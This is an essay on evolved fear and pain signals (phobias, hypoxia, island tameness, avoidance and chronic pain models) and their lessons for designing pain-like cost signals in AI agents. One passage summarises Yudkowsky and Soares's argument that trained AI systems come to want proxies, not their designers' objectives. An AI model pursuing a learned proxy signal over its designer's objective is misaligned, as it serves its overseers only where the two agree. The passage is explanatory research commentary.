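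Many phobias have no obvious connection to ancestral dangers. *Frequency of and sex distribution in specific phobia subtypes* counted phobias among people seeking treatment. Of 252 adults with an animal phobia, 80 feared spiders, 43 feared mice and rats, and 40 feared dogs. But 112 adults feared flying and 93 feared needles and injections. These counts are a poor guide to how common each fear is, because people tend to seek treatment for fears that disrupt their lives. Still, the mismatch account has to explain the fears of flying and needles. Fear of flying may come from older fears of heights and enclosed spaces, and fear of needles from an older fear of wounds, but explanations like these are easy to make up after the fact.

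People can develop strong reactions to modern dangers. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (2026) measured changes in the skin's electrical resistance, a sign of arousal, as people looked at pictures. Participants rated venomous snakes the most frightening category, but their skin response was no different for snakes than for firearms. Heights generally produced the strongest response. Pictures are a weak substitute for real threats, but the result counts against the idea that the body reacts only to old dangers.

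The evidence that mismatch causes chronic pain is weaker. Nesse and Schulkin list possible causes, including long hours of sitting, and the greater number of menstrual cycles in modern women, which may contribute to pelvic pain. They also ask whether growing up with few cuts and bruises changes a person's sensitivity to pain. In rats, repeated doses of opioids prolonged pain after surgery, so modern painkillers might also contribute. Nesse and Schulkin want studies of chronic pain among hunter-gatherers. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much chronic pain is due to modern life.

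### Why some fears are easier to learn

An evolved fear doesn't have to be present at birth. Selection can also make some fears easier to learn than others.

Early theories of conditioning assumed that an animal could learn to connect any cue with any harm about equally well (equipotentiality). Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, showed that this was wrong. They gave rats water with a distinctive taste, from a spout that set off a flash of light and a click at every lick. They made some of the rats ill with X-rays or lithium chloride, and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards, they tested the rats with the taste and with the light and noise separately. Rats that had been ill avoided the taste but not the light and noise, while rats that had been shocked did the opposite.

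All the rats had experienced the taste, light and noise together, so the result can't be due to one cue being easier to notice. The rats tended to associate illness with a taste and shocks with a sight or sound. This is a sensible bias for an animal that finds poison in its food and sees or hears its predators coming.

The bias toward blaming food for illness misleads when something else caused the illness. Bernstein (1978), in *Learned Taste Aversions in Children Receiving Chemotherapy*, gave children an unusual flavour of ice cream before chemotherapy that causes nausea. They later avoided the ice cream more often than children in the comparison groups did.

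The psychologist Martin Seligman called associations that animals learn this easily "prepared", and applied the idea to phobias. As *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* explains, he argued that prepared associations form faster, extinguish more slowly and are immune to instruction. On this theory, telling someone with a prepared fear of snakes that a snake is harmless should do little to reduce the fear.

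Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys learn some fears more easily than others. They edited videotapes of frightened monkeys to make them seem to react to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. Other monkeys each watched one kind of tape for 12 sessions. The viewers learned to fear the toy snake and the toy crocodile, but not the flowers or the toy rabbit.

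In a follow-up the next year, Cook and Mineka used the filmed snakes and flowers as cues in a task with food rewards. Monkeys learned about equally fast with either, so they could tell the flowers apart from other things and remember them. The earlier result therefore seems to reflect a specific readiness to connect snakes with fear, rather than less attention to the flowers.

These experiments support Seligman's claim about how fears form, but his claim about extinction has less support. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* describes the usual test. People see pictures of snakes and spiders and pictures of flowers and mushrooms, and a shock follows some of the pictures in each category. Experimenters measure the skin's electrical conductance, which increases with sweating. Once the shocks stop, a prepared fear should take longer to fade.

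In 2018, Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of this kind and found that only 10 of 27 tests gave a statistically significant result. They concluded that the effect replicates poorly, and suggested that selective publication might explain why the first experiments, between 1975 and 1981, were so successful.

In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice replies that small studies often fail to detect real effects, so counting successes and failures is misleading. If there were no effect, only one or two of the 27 tests should have been significant by chance, although unpublished failures could hide the true rate. Del Giudice therefore analysed only the significant results and found them stronger than selective reporting alone would produce.

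However, the effect he found was small. It accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in responses that other factors left unexplained, and only 1.2% without the studies from the group that first reported it. Reliably detecting an effect of 1.2% would take roughly 100 to 230 participants, but the median study had 54. Del Giudice concludes that the data tentatively support slower extinction but that the effect may be too weak to explain phobias.

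Prepared fears may also respond to experience. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* compared snake experts, firefighters and students, and found that people with more experience of snakes feared them less. Even people who had been bitten were less afraid of snakes than others were, though they were no less afraid of other common objects of phobias. This may be partly because people who don't mind snakes choose to work with them.

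An outer loop could give an artificial agent a similar bias by making its cost predictor learn faster from some cues than from others. That bias could also become outdated, and the agent might then be slow to learn about a new hazard even if its cost signal registered the harm correctly every time.

### Dangers without an alarm

Pain can teach an animal to avoid many new hazards, so it is least protected against dangers that cause no pain or that kill at the first encounter.

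Animals are often not wary enough of introduced predators. Biologists measure wariness by flight initiation distance, which is how close a predator gets before the animal flees. *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014) compared 66 species of lizard and found shorter distances on islands than on the mainland. Islands often lack some kinds of predator, and a lizard that hides unnecessarily loses time it could spend feeding or warming itself in the sun (*What Need for Speed?*, 2025). Selection therefore tends to weaken defences that animals no longer use.

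Island animals often have little fear of predators, which leaves them vulnerable when people bring in cats. *What Need for Speed?* attributes at least 48 extinctions of island species to feral cats. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* (2024) cites an estimate that 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, and attributes much of this to island tameness. Small ranges and habitat loss must also have contributed. Not all island animals are tame, and the same paper describes an unusually defensive island population of rattlesnakes.

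Marine iguanas in the Galápagos show that an alarm can be partly missing. In *A physiological basis for island tameness*, the iguanas' hearts sped up markedly before they fled from a native predator. They also fled from an unfamiliar predator, but without the rise in heart rate that prepares them for a quick escape. Vitousek, Romero and colleagues (2010), in *Island tameness*, attribute such weak escapes both to poor recognition of predators and to a deficit in catecholamines, hormones such as adrenaline. Berger and colleagues (2007) found that iguanas adjust their flight distance and stress hormones when new predators arrive, but still don't flee early enough to cope with them.

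An animal can also lack an alarm because of how it was raised. *Rapid loss of antipredatory behaviour in captive-bred birds* describes an experiment that presented a model predator to parrots and songbirds from the pet trade. Among wild-caught species, 94.3% of the birds responded, compared with 10.9% among captive-bred species. The gap was similar within species, at 90% for wild-caught birds and 10% for captive-born ones. Evolution would have had very little time to produce such a large difference within a species, so most of it probably comes from the birds' experience. The equivalent in an artificial agent would be a sound cost signal with a cost predictor that had never been trained on the hazard. More training in the inner loop could fix that, if the agent survived the training.

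Lack of oxygen, or hypoxia, is dangerous but causes no pain. In *Beware of Hypoxia*, an article for pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boshers warns that the body has no effective warning system against it. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide in the blood. *Acute dyspnea in the emergency department* reports that a rise of just 4 mmHg in its pressure can make a healthy person feel short of breath. Oxygen pressure has to fall much further to have the same effect, from a normal 80–100 mmHg, roughly, to below about 60.

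Carbon dioxide is a good proxy for suffocation at ground level, because it builds up as oxygen runs out when someone is underwater or choking. But in the thin air at high altitude, a pilot gets too little oxygen and breathes harder. The extra breathing flushes out carbon dioxide, which weakens the urge to breathe. *Happy or Silent Hypoxia in COVID-19* (Akoumianaki, Vaporidi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the response to low oxygen virtually disappears once carbon dioxide is about 10 mmHg below its usual level. The paper uses the same mechanism to help explain why some COVID-19 patients with dangerously low oxygen did not feel breathless.

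People can sense low oxygen to some extent. The carotid bodies, small organs in the neck, respond to it, and *Physiology of nitrogen* (2025) argues that the extra breathing they trigger is especially likely to feel uncomfortable. Moosavi, Golestanian and colleagues (2003), in *Hypoxic and hypercapnic drives to breathe generate equivalent levels of air hunger*, found that low oxygen and high carbon dioxide feel equally bad if they increase the drive to breathe by the same amount. But oxygen has to fall a long way before that drive increases much, and breathing harder then reduces it again.

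Hanakova, Socha and colleagues (2026), in *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure*, measured how well people notice hypoxia. Their 23 participants, most of them active pilots, breathed ordinary air through a mask for 15 minutes and later air with 9% oxygen, equivalent to an altitude of about 20,300 feet. Thirteen reported hypoxia on the low-oxygen air, and five reported it on ordinary air. In signal detection terms, this puts danger and safety only about one standard deviation apart, half the separation in the previous section's worked example. Participants found breathing less comfortable on the low-oxygen air, but their discomfort did not track how much oxygen they had lost. Everyone had the ordinary air first, so practice or expectation may have affected the results.

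Hypoxia also impairs the person who needs to notice it. An FAA brochure describes loss of judgment as the usual first sign. In 1999, a Learjet flying from Orlando to Dallas crashed, killing everyone on board. *Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms* reports that investigators identified hypoxia as a significant contributor.

Training can partly make up for the lack of a natural warning of low oxygen. Military pilots experience hypoxia in a controlled setting to learn their own symptoms, such as dizziness or blurred vision. Hanakova and colleagues cite studies in which more than 90% of pilots recognised hypoxia after such training, compared with a minority beforehand. The skill fades, so NATO requires a refresher at least every five years.

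### From old signals to misaligned goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of advanced AI, draw a much broader lesson from evolution. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training an AI to do one thing is likely to produce an AI that wants something else. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but it produced people who want things that used to correlate with that, such as sweet food and sex, rather than people who care above all about spreading their genes. People can now satisfy those wants with artificial sweeteners and sex using contraception, which do nothing to spread their genes.

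*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the book's online supplement, applies this reasoning to kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares describe friendship as "a distant echo of our need for allies in a tribal setting". They guess that empathy began as a shortcut for predicting other people. Because human brains are alike, our ancestors could use their own to simulate someone else's. But they could not fully separate the simulation from their own feelings, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe.

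An AI does not start out with a humanlike brain to use in this way, so it has to learn about people from scratch, as things unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think expecting an AI to develop human kindness is like expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood because human arms are. They also point to how much people's values differ, which is a bad sign for an engineer who needs a predictable result. They think the problem is probably solvable with many decades of work and unlimited retries, but that we won't get unlimited retries.

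This argument can confuse two claims. One is that a signal no longer tracks what it used to track. The other is that the agent never cared about what the signal stood for, even when the signal was accurate.

Only the first claim is true of a pilot with hypoxia. Her body fails to warn her that she is short of oxygen, but she wants enough of it and will put on her mask if an instrument alerts her in time. A prehistoric forager eating honey fits only the second claim. Sweetness was still a good guide to nutrition, but he ate the honey because it was sweet, and had no concept of fitness to care about. His behaviour would not have shown whether he was seeking sweetness or fitness.

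The island animals are evidence only for the first claim. Contraception is better evidence for the second, because people who use it usually know exactly how it affects reproduction, and more information would not change their minds. But someone with a phobia of spiders may know that a spider is harmless and wish the fear would go away. The evolved signal still influences her behaviour, but it has not become one of her goals. So a creature does not always end up wanting whatever its signals reward.

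People want relief from pain for its own sake, even when the pain is useful. Nesse and Schulkin report that patients with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints, which then deteriorate faster.

Critics dispute whether evolution is similar enough to AI training for the second claim to apply to AI in general. But something close to that claim is true by design for an agent with a meta-learned cost signal, because the agent learns from that signal, $r$, and not from the designer's objective, $F$. If such an agent learned to avoid hisses because $r$ assigns them a cost, showing it that the hisses now come from a leaking pipe would not remove that cost. Rerunning the outer loop in the new environment could produce a signal that penalises the new hazard and not the pipe's hiss, if the agent's sensors can detect the new hazard. The agent would then behave better,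 but it would still pursue $r$, and its behaviour would serve $F$ only where $r$ and $F$ agreed.

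## The view that avoidance and learning keep a false alarm alive

A false alarm can also start within an animal's lifetime, even when its surroundings haven't changed and its pain signal works properly. An animal gets hurt by bad luck, learns to expect harm in that place and stays away, so it misses the experience that would have shown the expectation to be wrong. On this view, the fault in many phobias and much chronic pain lies in the prediction of harm, which is no longer tested against experience.

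### The avoidance trap

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning, describes how an animal's expectation of harm, $V$, changes after each encounter with a cue:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(\lambda - V)$$

This is the earlier formula for a cost predictor, with the same learning rate, $\alpha$, but no term for later costs. Here $\lambda$ is 1 if harm follows and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the animal avoids any place where $V$ is above 0.2. It drinks at a new water hole, where it expects no harm, and a falling branch injures it. $V$ rises to 0.3, so the animal never returns and $V$ stays at 0.3. Two harmless visits would have lowered $V$ to 0.21 and then to about 0.15, which is low enough for the animal to drink there again.

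The rule updates $V$ in the same way after a safe visit as after an injury, but avoidance makes overestimates of harm last longer than underestimates. An animal that expects too little harm keeps visiting until an injury corrects its estimate, but one that expects too much stops visiting and gets no further evidence. If one visit in 50 to the water hole causes an injury, the right value of $V$ is 0.02, a tenth of the threshold, so the water is well worth the risk. But the first injury always raises $V$ to 0.3, which is above the threshold. About 64% of animals will have been injured within 50 visits and 98% within 200, so nearly all of them end up avoiding a place that they should all be using.

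An animal that occasionally ignored its fear could unlearn a false alarm. If it went to the water hole one time in 20 when it would normally stay away, it would make its two visits after an average of 40 such occasions. Engineers build similar random actions into the training of many agents and call this exploration. They often reduce or remove it once an agent is in use, and an agent that wrongly avoids something may then have no way to discover its mistake. Exploration also exposes the animal or agent to any dangers that are real.

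### Animals that went on avoiding

The best-known evidence that avoidance keeps a false alarm alive comes from experiments in which Richard Solomon, Lyman Wynne and their colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a buzzer sounded, to avoid a shock. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues report in *Avoidance learning* (2015) that the dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had turned off the shock device for good. A dog that jumps every time never learns that staying put is now safe.

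However, the dogs still jumped after the experimenters had repeatedly sounded the buzzer without any shock, which usually extinguishes fear. This was a problem for the leading explanation of avoidance at the time, Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, which held that an animal first learns to fear a cue and that relief at getting away then rewards the escape. If fear were the motive for jumping, extinguishing the fear should have stopped the jumping. Krypotos and colleagues conclude that fear sometimes maintains avoidance and sometimes doesn't. The equivalent in an artificial agent would be a policy that stays the same after experience has corrected the cost predictor.

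The evidence from rats is also mixed. Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain with an inhibited temperament, avoid shocks so reliably that they cannot discover when the shocks have stopped, according to *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability*. This is how avoidance would keep a false alarm alive. But these rats do avoid less by the end of a session without shocks, and then avoid again on the first trial of the next session. By then they have had evidence that the shocks stopped, so their behaviour looks more like the return of an extinguished fear.

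In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats spent either 8 or 20 days learning to escape a shock by getting onto a platform when a tone sounded. For the next four days, the tone sounded without a shock while a plastic barrier kept them off the platform, so all the rats got the same evidence of safety. The two groups froze equally at first, but the rats with 20 days of training froze more on the last day. Longer training seemed to make rats slower to learn that the tone was safe, even when they could not reach the platform. By contrast, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports no effect.

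The same paper describes human experiments in which extinction worked less well when people could still avoid the harm during the procedure. It adds that avoidance is not always bad for patients, because people who can use a safety behaviour may be more willing to put up with exposure therapy, in which they repeatedly face what they fear.

How much one gives up by avoiding a threat probably also affects whether the avoidance lasts. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, the colour of a lamp in a picture signalled an electric shock, which people could prevent by clicking a button. This sort of avoidance persists after fear extinction, and the paper compares it to the habit of carrying anxiety pills. An animal that gives up water to stay safe has a reason to try the water hole again, but someone who carries pills gives up almost nothing, so she has little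 reason to find out whether she could manage without them.

### Chronic pain

Cordier and Diers (2018), in *Learning and Unlearning of Pain*, define pain as chronic when it lasts for at least three to six months, or for longer than the injury should take to heal, and add that it often has no identifiable direct cause. Eckert, Pabst and Endres (2022), in *A Bayesian model for chronic pain*, estimate that around 20% of adults and children have chronic pain, while *A Computational Framework for Understanding the Impact of Prior Experiences* puts the figure at more than 30% of people worldwide. In the United States, 10% of people report severe chronic back pain, which Nesse and Schulkin call the largest single cause of years lived with disability.

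Sensitisation, the change that helped the injured squid, is part of the explanation. It affects circuits in the spinal cord and brain as well as the nociceptors. Things that always hurt now hurt more (hyperalgesia), and a light touch or mild warmth may start to hurt too (allodynia). Sensitisation normally fades as the wound heals. Nesse and Schulkin think that what turns it off matters even more for chronic pain than what turns it on. They ask which cues signal to the body that healing is over, and whether painkillers might interfere with them. Williams is surprised that researchers have paid so little attention to this question.

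Sensitisation also makes the avoidance trap harder to escape, because bending a sensitised back hurts even if the injury has healed. If each bend hurts half as much as the original injury, so that $\lambda$ is 0.5, two more tries confirm the patient's fear and raise $V$ from 0.3 to 0.36 and then 0.40.

Researchers usually regard lasting pain as a malfunction, but Williams argues that the vigilance it brings may benefit an animal in a dangerous place. She cites an experiment in which mice could take a short or a long route to a reward. When the short route smelled of fox, mice with lasting nerve pain were much more likely than pain-free mice to take the long one. She also reports that squid injured when young stay sensitised for life.

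Pain makes animals move less, but few wild animals can go long without foraging. Williams describes a version of the mismatch hypothesis in which people and pets can stay still for months because others feed and protect them, and this inactivity may itself prolong the pain. She admits that evidence for this is hard to get. The best support is that exercise, even when forced, reduces sensitisation and pain in rodents, and there is some evidence of the same effect in people.

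The results in mice are reasonable evidence that lasting pain can help an animal that lives near foxes, but weak evidence that twenty years of back pain helps an office worker. The rodent exercise studies suggest that some lasting pain is avoidable.

### The fear-avoidance model

The psychologists Johan Vlaeyen and Steven Linton did the most to develop the fear-avoidance model, which describes how avoidance can prolong chronic pain. Suppose a woman hurts her back lifting a box. She takes the pain as a sign of damage, becomes afraid of bending and stops doing it. Her muscles weaken, so ordinary tasks become harder and more painful. She also never finds out that bending has become safe.

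Rest can reinforce avoidance. Cordier and Diers describe a patient who walks until it hurts and then sits down until the pain eases. The relief rewards sitting down, and over time he walks less. They recommend stopping before the pain starts. For example, a patient counts how many stairs she can climb in a minute, and from then on climbs only 80% as many per minute. For a similar reason, they recommend taking painkillers at fixed times instead of when the pain is at its worst.

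Treatment provides some of the best evidence for the model. In exposure therapy for back pain, a therapist might guide a patient through lifting heavier and heavier baskets. Eckert and colleagues cite evidence that exposure therapy reduces disability more than cognitive behavioural therapy does in people with chronic low back pain. They describe the effects of cognitive behavioural therapy on pain, mood and disability as statistically significant but small. But lifting baskets for weeks is also exercise, so an improvement does not prove that fear kept the pain going.

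The model explains disability better than it explains pain. In *Homeostasis after injury*, Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026) call the model largely qualitative. They accept that it clearly connects avoidance with lasting fear, but point out that it connects fear with lasting pain indirectly, through weakened muscles and disability. The model also has no formal account of how people form and revise beliefs about their injuries. Cause and effect are hard to separate too, because people with worse pain have better reasons to fear moving.

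An older theory has the same difficulty. Wilbert Fordyce argued that other people's sympathy rewards groaning and limping, and so helps make pain chronic. Patients with more attentive partners do tend to be more disabled. But Williams points out that greater disability may bring more help, and that the evidence for Fordyce's theory is weaker in less tightly controlled experiments.

### When harmless signals carry no information

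People with chronic pain may have plenty of harmless sensations and still be in pain. Eckert and colleagues model this as a failure to learn from those sensations. In their model, the body is in one of two hidden states, "pain" or "no pain", and the brain has to infer which one from signals that are either noxious or harmless. The probability the brain assigns to the "pain" state represents the pain the person feels.

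At each step, the brain first predicts the state and then corrects the prediction with the new signal. If $B$ is the current belief in pain, $a$ is the probability that pain continues and $b$ is the probability that it starts, the prediction is

$$B' = aB + b(1-B)$$

After a signal $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$B_{\text{new}} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{pain})\,B'}{P(o \mid \text{pain})\,B' + P(o \mid \text{no pain})\,(1-B')}$$

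Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, who built the model into learning agents, reprint these parameters:

| | Normal | Chronic |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief in pain | 0.223 | 0.777 |
| Probability that pain continues, $a$ | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Probability that pain starts, $b$ | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Probability of a noxious signal in pain | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability of a noxious signal without pain | 0.1 | 0.6 |

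In the normal model, the belief that pain is present starts at 0.22. A noxious signal is eight times as likely with pain as without it, so one signal raises the belief to 0.70. Most pain is likely to pass under this model, so the prediction for the next step falls to 0.27, and a harmless signal then lowers the belief to 0.08.

In the chronic model, a noxious signal is equally likely in either state, and so is a harmless one. Signals therefore carry no information, and the belief settles at $b/(1-a+b)$, which here is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. It gets close to that value quickly from any starting point. If some treatment reduced the belief to zero, it would be back at 0.70 one step later and 0.77 the step after. In their text, Eckert and colleagues use an initial belief of 0.9 for the chronic case, which these transitions would reduce to 0.79 in one step.

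Eckert and colleagues also simulated exposure therapy as ten sessions of harmless signals spread over fifty steps. They chose transition probabilities that hold the belief at 0.7. When the simulated patient could not tell the two kinds of signal apart, the belief dipped slightly and went back up. When the patient could, it fell faster and stayed low for longer. They suggest that some patients may need to relearn what harmless sensations feel like before exposure can help them much.

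But clear signals alone would not cure this patient completely. She would also have to change her mind about how long pain lasts. If we give the chronic model the normal model's signals and leave its other parameters alone, an unbroken run of harmless signals lowers the belief only to about 0.39, because the model still predicts that the pain will return.

In the model, these parameters are enough to produce persistent pain. But Eckert and colleagues chose the values themselves and had not fitted them to patients, so the model doesn't show that patients have them. They propose measuring how people with and without chronic pain rate stimuli of known strength, which would be a fair test of that. The model also doesn't explain how someone's parameters change from the normal values in the table to the chronic ones.

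### Protecting an injury that has healed

The people in that model receive signals but cannot choose actions, such as bending over to see what happens, so avoidance plays no part. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* distinguishes models of how the brain infers the body's state from models of how it chooses actions. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour combine the two.

They imagine a patient who is deciding whether to go out for groceries. Her injury has either healed or not, and this doesn't change while she decides. She has four options, with these payoffs:

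| Option | If still injured | If healed |
|---|---|---|
| Go out | −400 | +100 |
| Rest and recover | +100 | −100 |
| Check the injury | −4 | 0 |
| Wait | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Going out or resting ends the episode. After checking or waiting, she gets some information and can choose again. If she had to decide immediately, under these payoffs she should go out only if the chance that she is still injured is below 2/7, or about 29%. When she is unsure, gathering evidence first can be worthwhile, even if it hurts. This would explain why people prod their bruises and try out sore joints.

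One check is as informative as 36 waits. The average reading from a check differs by one standard deviation between an injured body and a healed one, while the average reading from a wait differs by only a sixth of a standard deviation.

In the model, a check hurts in proportion to how strongly the patient believes she is injured. At a belief of 0.6, a check has an expected cost of 2.4, which counts as pain even if her body has healed. The belief itself represents her continuing ache. A false belief that she is injured therefore makes her ache and also makes it more painful to find out that the belief is false.

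Mahajan and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated episodes in which the injury had healed. When the penalty for checking an injured body was 4, the simulated patient checked, and her belief that she was injured fell towards zero. When the penalty was 16, she preferred to wait, so her belief changed very little and she more often made the wrong decision to rest. Waiting still provides a little evidence, so it can prolong the mistake but doesn't make it permanent, and the trap is less complete than the one at the water hole.

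The simulated patient always picks the best option given her beliefs and the payoffs, so the trap does not require irrational fear. She cannot tell whether she has healed or is still injured, and a policy that is best on average across both cases will leave some healed patients resting. This resembles the smoke detector principle, except that here the false alarm also slows its own correction. When a healed patient began almost certain that she was injured, the mistake lasted longer, even though the penalty for checking was only 4.

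It is not yet clear how far this applies to real patients. Mahajan and colleagues say they chose the payoffs "rather arbitrarily", and they have not yet fitted the model to behaviour or brain data. They suggest knee ligament tears as a test case. They also mention a puzzling finding about sciatica, a pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve. Patients who begin with muscle weakness, a worse symptom, tend to do better. Their explanation, which they proposed after the finding was known, is that returning strength might give those patients clear evidence of recovery, which an ambiguous ache does not provide.

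### A robot hand that would not touch anything

Something close to the avoidance trap has occurred in a robot. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot hand with five fingers to press a block without hitting it hard. The hand got a reward of 1 for pressing with more than 5 newtons of force. It also got a penalty for impact, which they describe as a "pain" signal and define by the increase in force from one moment to the next. If a sensor registers an increase of $m$ newtons, the penalty is

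$$m \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{2(m-2)}}\right)$$

The penalty is about 0.12 for an increase of 1 newton and about 5 for an increase of 5 newtons. A hand that reaches 5 newtons in one blow therefore loses far more than the reward of 1. If it reaches the same force in ten steps of half a newton, the penalties total only about 0.24, and it keeps most of the reward. The penalty was sensible, because it made gentle pressing the right solution.

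The simulated hand did not learn to touch the block gently. With the reward alone, it learned the task quickly but struck the block hard. When the penalty was added, it learned to avoid all contact, because it received the penalty many times before it earned the reward. It then had no chance to discover that gentle contact brought little penalty.

Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of curiosity as a remedy. One rewarded the hand when its movements or sensations were unexpected. The hand took up unusual postures but did not touch much, and it still failed to learn the task. The other rewarded the hand when an impact penalty differed from the predictions of five neural networks that learned to predict it. This hand learned to press the block gently, and as fast as the hand that had no penalty. On a physical robot hand, the same method worked best.

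A second task used a fragile block, which broke if an impact exceeded 3 newtons. The hand failed this task even without the impact penalty. It broke the block a few times, lost 0.5 each time, and learned to leave it alone, although success was worth 5. Adding the impact penalty improved learning, especially when combined with curiosity about the penalty. Breaking the block only indicates that something went wrong, but the hand can learn from a graded penalty that a light touch is better than a hard one. A pain-like signal can therefore cause this kind of avoidance or help an agent overcome it, depending on how much information the signal carries.

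The parallel with animals has limits. People wrote the impact penalty, so the experiment didn't directly test meta-learned cost signals, and pressing one block is a simple task. The hand also became trapped before it had learned to do anything useful, unlike a person who gives up an activity after an injury. But an agent with a meta-learned cost signal could get stuck in the same way, because the trap depends on what the agent stops doing, not on who wrote the signal.

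The bonus for curiosity about the penalty worked without weakening the penalty itself, which still discouraged hard blows. Another option is to weight an agent's fear by its uncertainty, so its caution relaxes as it learns. Either method needs a limit on how much harm the agent may do while it collects evidence. Huang and colleagues reduced the curiosity bonus as the penalty grew, so the hand explored light contact in detail but learned only roughly how bad a hard blow would be.

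## The view that agents should be given a separate pain-like signal

In the robot hand experiment, the reward for pressing and the penalty for impact were added together, so one could cancel the other. Some researchers think an agent should have a harm signal that its rewards and plans cannot cancel so easily. The human evidence for this comes mostly from people who feel little or no pain.

### Life without pain

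Knowing that something is harmful does not replace pain. The essayist Gwern Branwen collects several cases in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Members of the Marsili family have a mutation that partly impairs their sense of pain. Injuries hurt them only briefly, and they have had many broken bones and scars. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with two different mutations, regularly burns or cuts herself doing housework. She broke her arm roller-skating as a child and went without treatment until it had set at an odd angle. As an adult, she put off treatment for a damaged hip, and then for an arthritic hand, until it was almost too late.

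Cameron presumably knows as well as anyone that burns and broken bones are bad for her, but she lacks something that forces her to act on that knowledge. Her case does not isolate the effect of her insensitivity to pain, though, because she is also unusually forgetful, and one of her mutations is associated with low anxiety. Either could make a person careless about injuries.

Other cases suggest that detecting an injury and minding it are separate. Some patients who get morphine after a pain has started report that it is as intense as ever but no longer bothers them, and people who have had lobotomies describe something similar. People with a condition called pain asymbolia recognise pain but do not find it unpleasant, and Branwen reports that they maim and even kill themselves. A person can also find a stimulus unpleasant without recognising it as pain. After a stroke, a German patient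 could not feel heat normally on one side of his body. When researchers heated a spot on his arm on that side, he became agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling, but he would not call it pain or burning.

If these cases are a guide, an artificial agent needs to detect damage and change what it does in response.

### Pain as a check on planning

Hunger and thirst also interrupt people, but a busy person can usually ignore them. Branwen asks why evolution did not make pain as easy to ignore, given how much trouble chronic pain causes.

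Branwen's answer starts from a company whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. This feedback is reliable but, like a count of descendants, far too sparse to learn from. Companies therefore rely on internal measures, such as the number of daily users, which provide much more information but can be misleading. Companies whose measures mislead them too badly eventually go bankrupt.

DeepMind used the same arrangement to train agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Each agent learned quickly from points it earned during a game. A slower process compared 30 agents by the matches they won and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. This adjusted how much each game event was worth to the agents.

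Branwen suggests that the painfulness of pain does a similar job within one life, by checking fast but fallible planning against a slower standard. The essay borrows an example from the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, who imagined a mind that would enjoy running across burning sand to reach water because it was the right thing to do. Branwen argues that such a mind, which feels good whenever it follows its plan, would get no warning if there were no water or if the sand were hotter than expected. A human runner's feet hurt more and more, and at some point the pain outweighs the hope of water. People can endure pain for a good enough reason, such as a vaccination, but they cannot turn it off, as some patients did with artificial pain devices.

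This is a good argument for keeping an agent's harm signal out of its planner's control. It is a weaker argument for separating that signal from reward, since an ordinary reward function that the runner could not edit would also check the runner's plan. Pain is also only a proxy for harm, unlike bankruptcy or death, so an agent that relied on a badly set pain signal would misjudge harm.

### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

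The computer scientist Yann LeCun put a signal of this kind at the centre of a design for intelligent machines, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). As Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes it, a cost module produces a single number for the agent's level of discomfort. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of built-in limits on its behaviour. For a robot, LeCun's examples include excessive force, dangerous temperatures and low energy reserves. The other part is a trainable critic that predicts cost. The agent looks for actions that will keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

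LeCun himself likens the intrinsic cost to an animal's pain and the critic to its fear, in passages that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to stop the agent's behaviour from collapsing or drifting in a bad direction.

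A fixed pain-like signal would prevent the agent from learning to suppress it, but would also preserve any error in it. If an engineer set a robot's force limit too low, the robot would register every firm handshake as damage for as long as it operated.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), a later proposal, keeps the signal fixed during an agent's lifetime but lets an outer loop change it between lifetimes. In this design, System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls how the other two learn. System M receives signals from the agent's body, including pain detectors and energy levels, and can respond by switching between exploring and planning, replaying memories, or turning learning on and off. Pain would therefore affect how the agent learns as well as what it avoids.

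In this design, the outer loop sets System M and the starting state of the other two systems, and scores each agent over its whole life. People write only the scoring function and the environments. The agent's response to its pain detectors would then be meta-learned. This matches animals more closely than a cost an engineer writes by hand.

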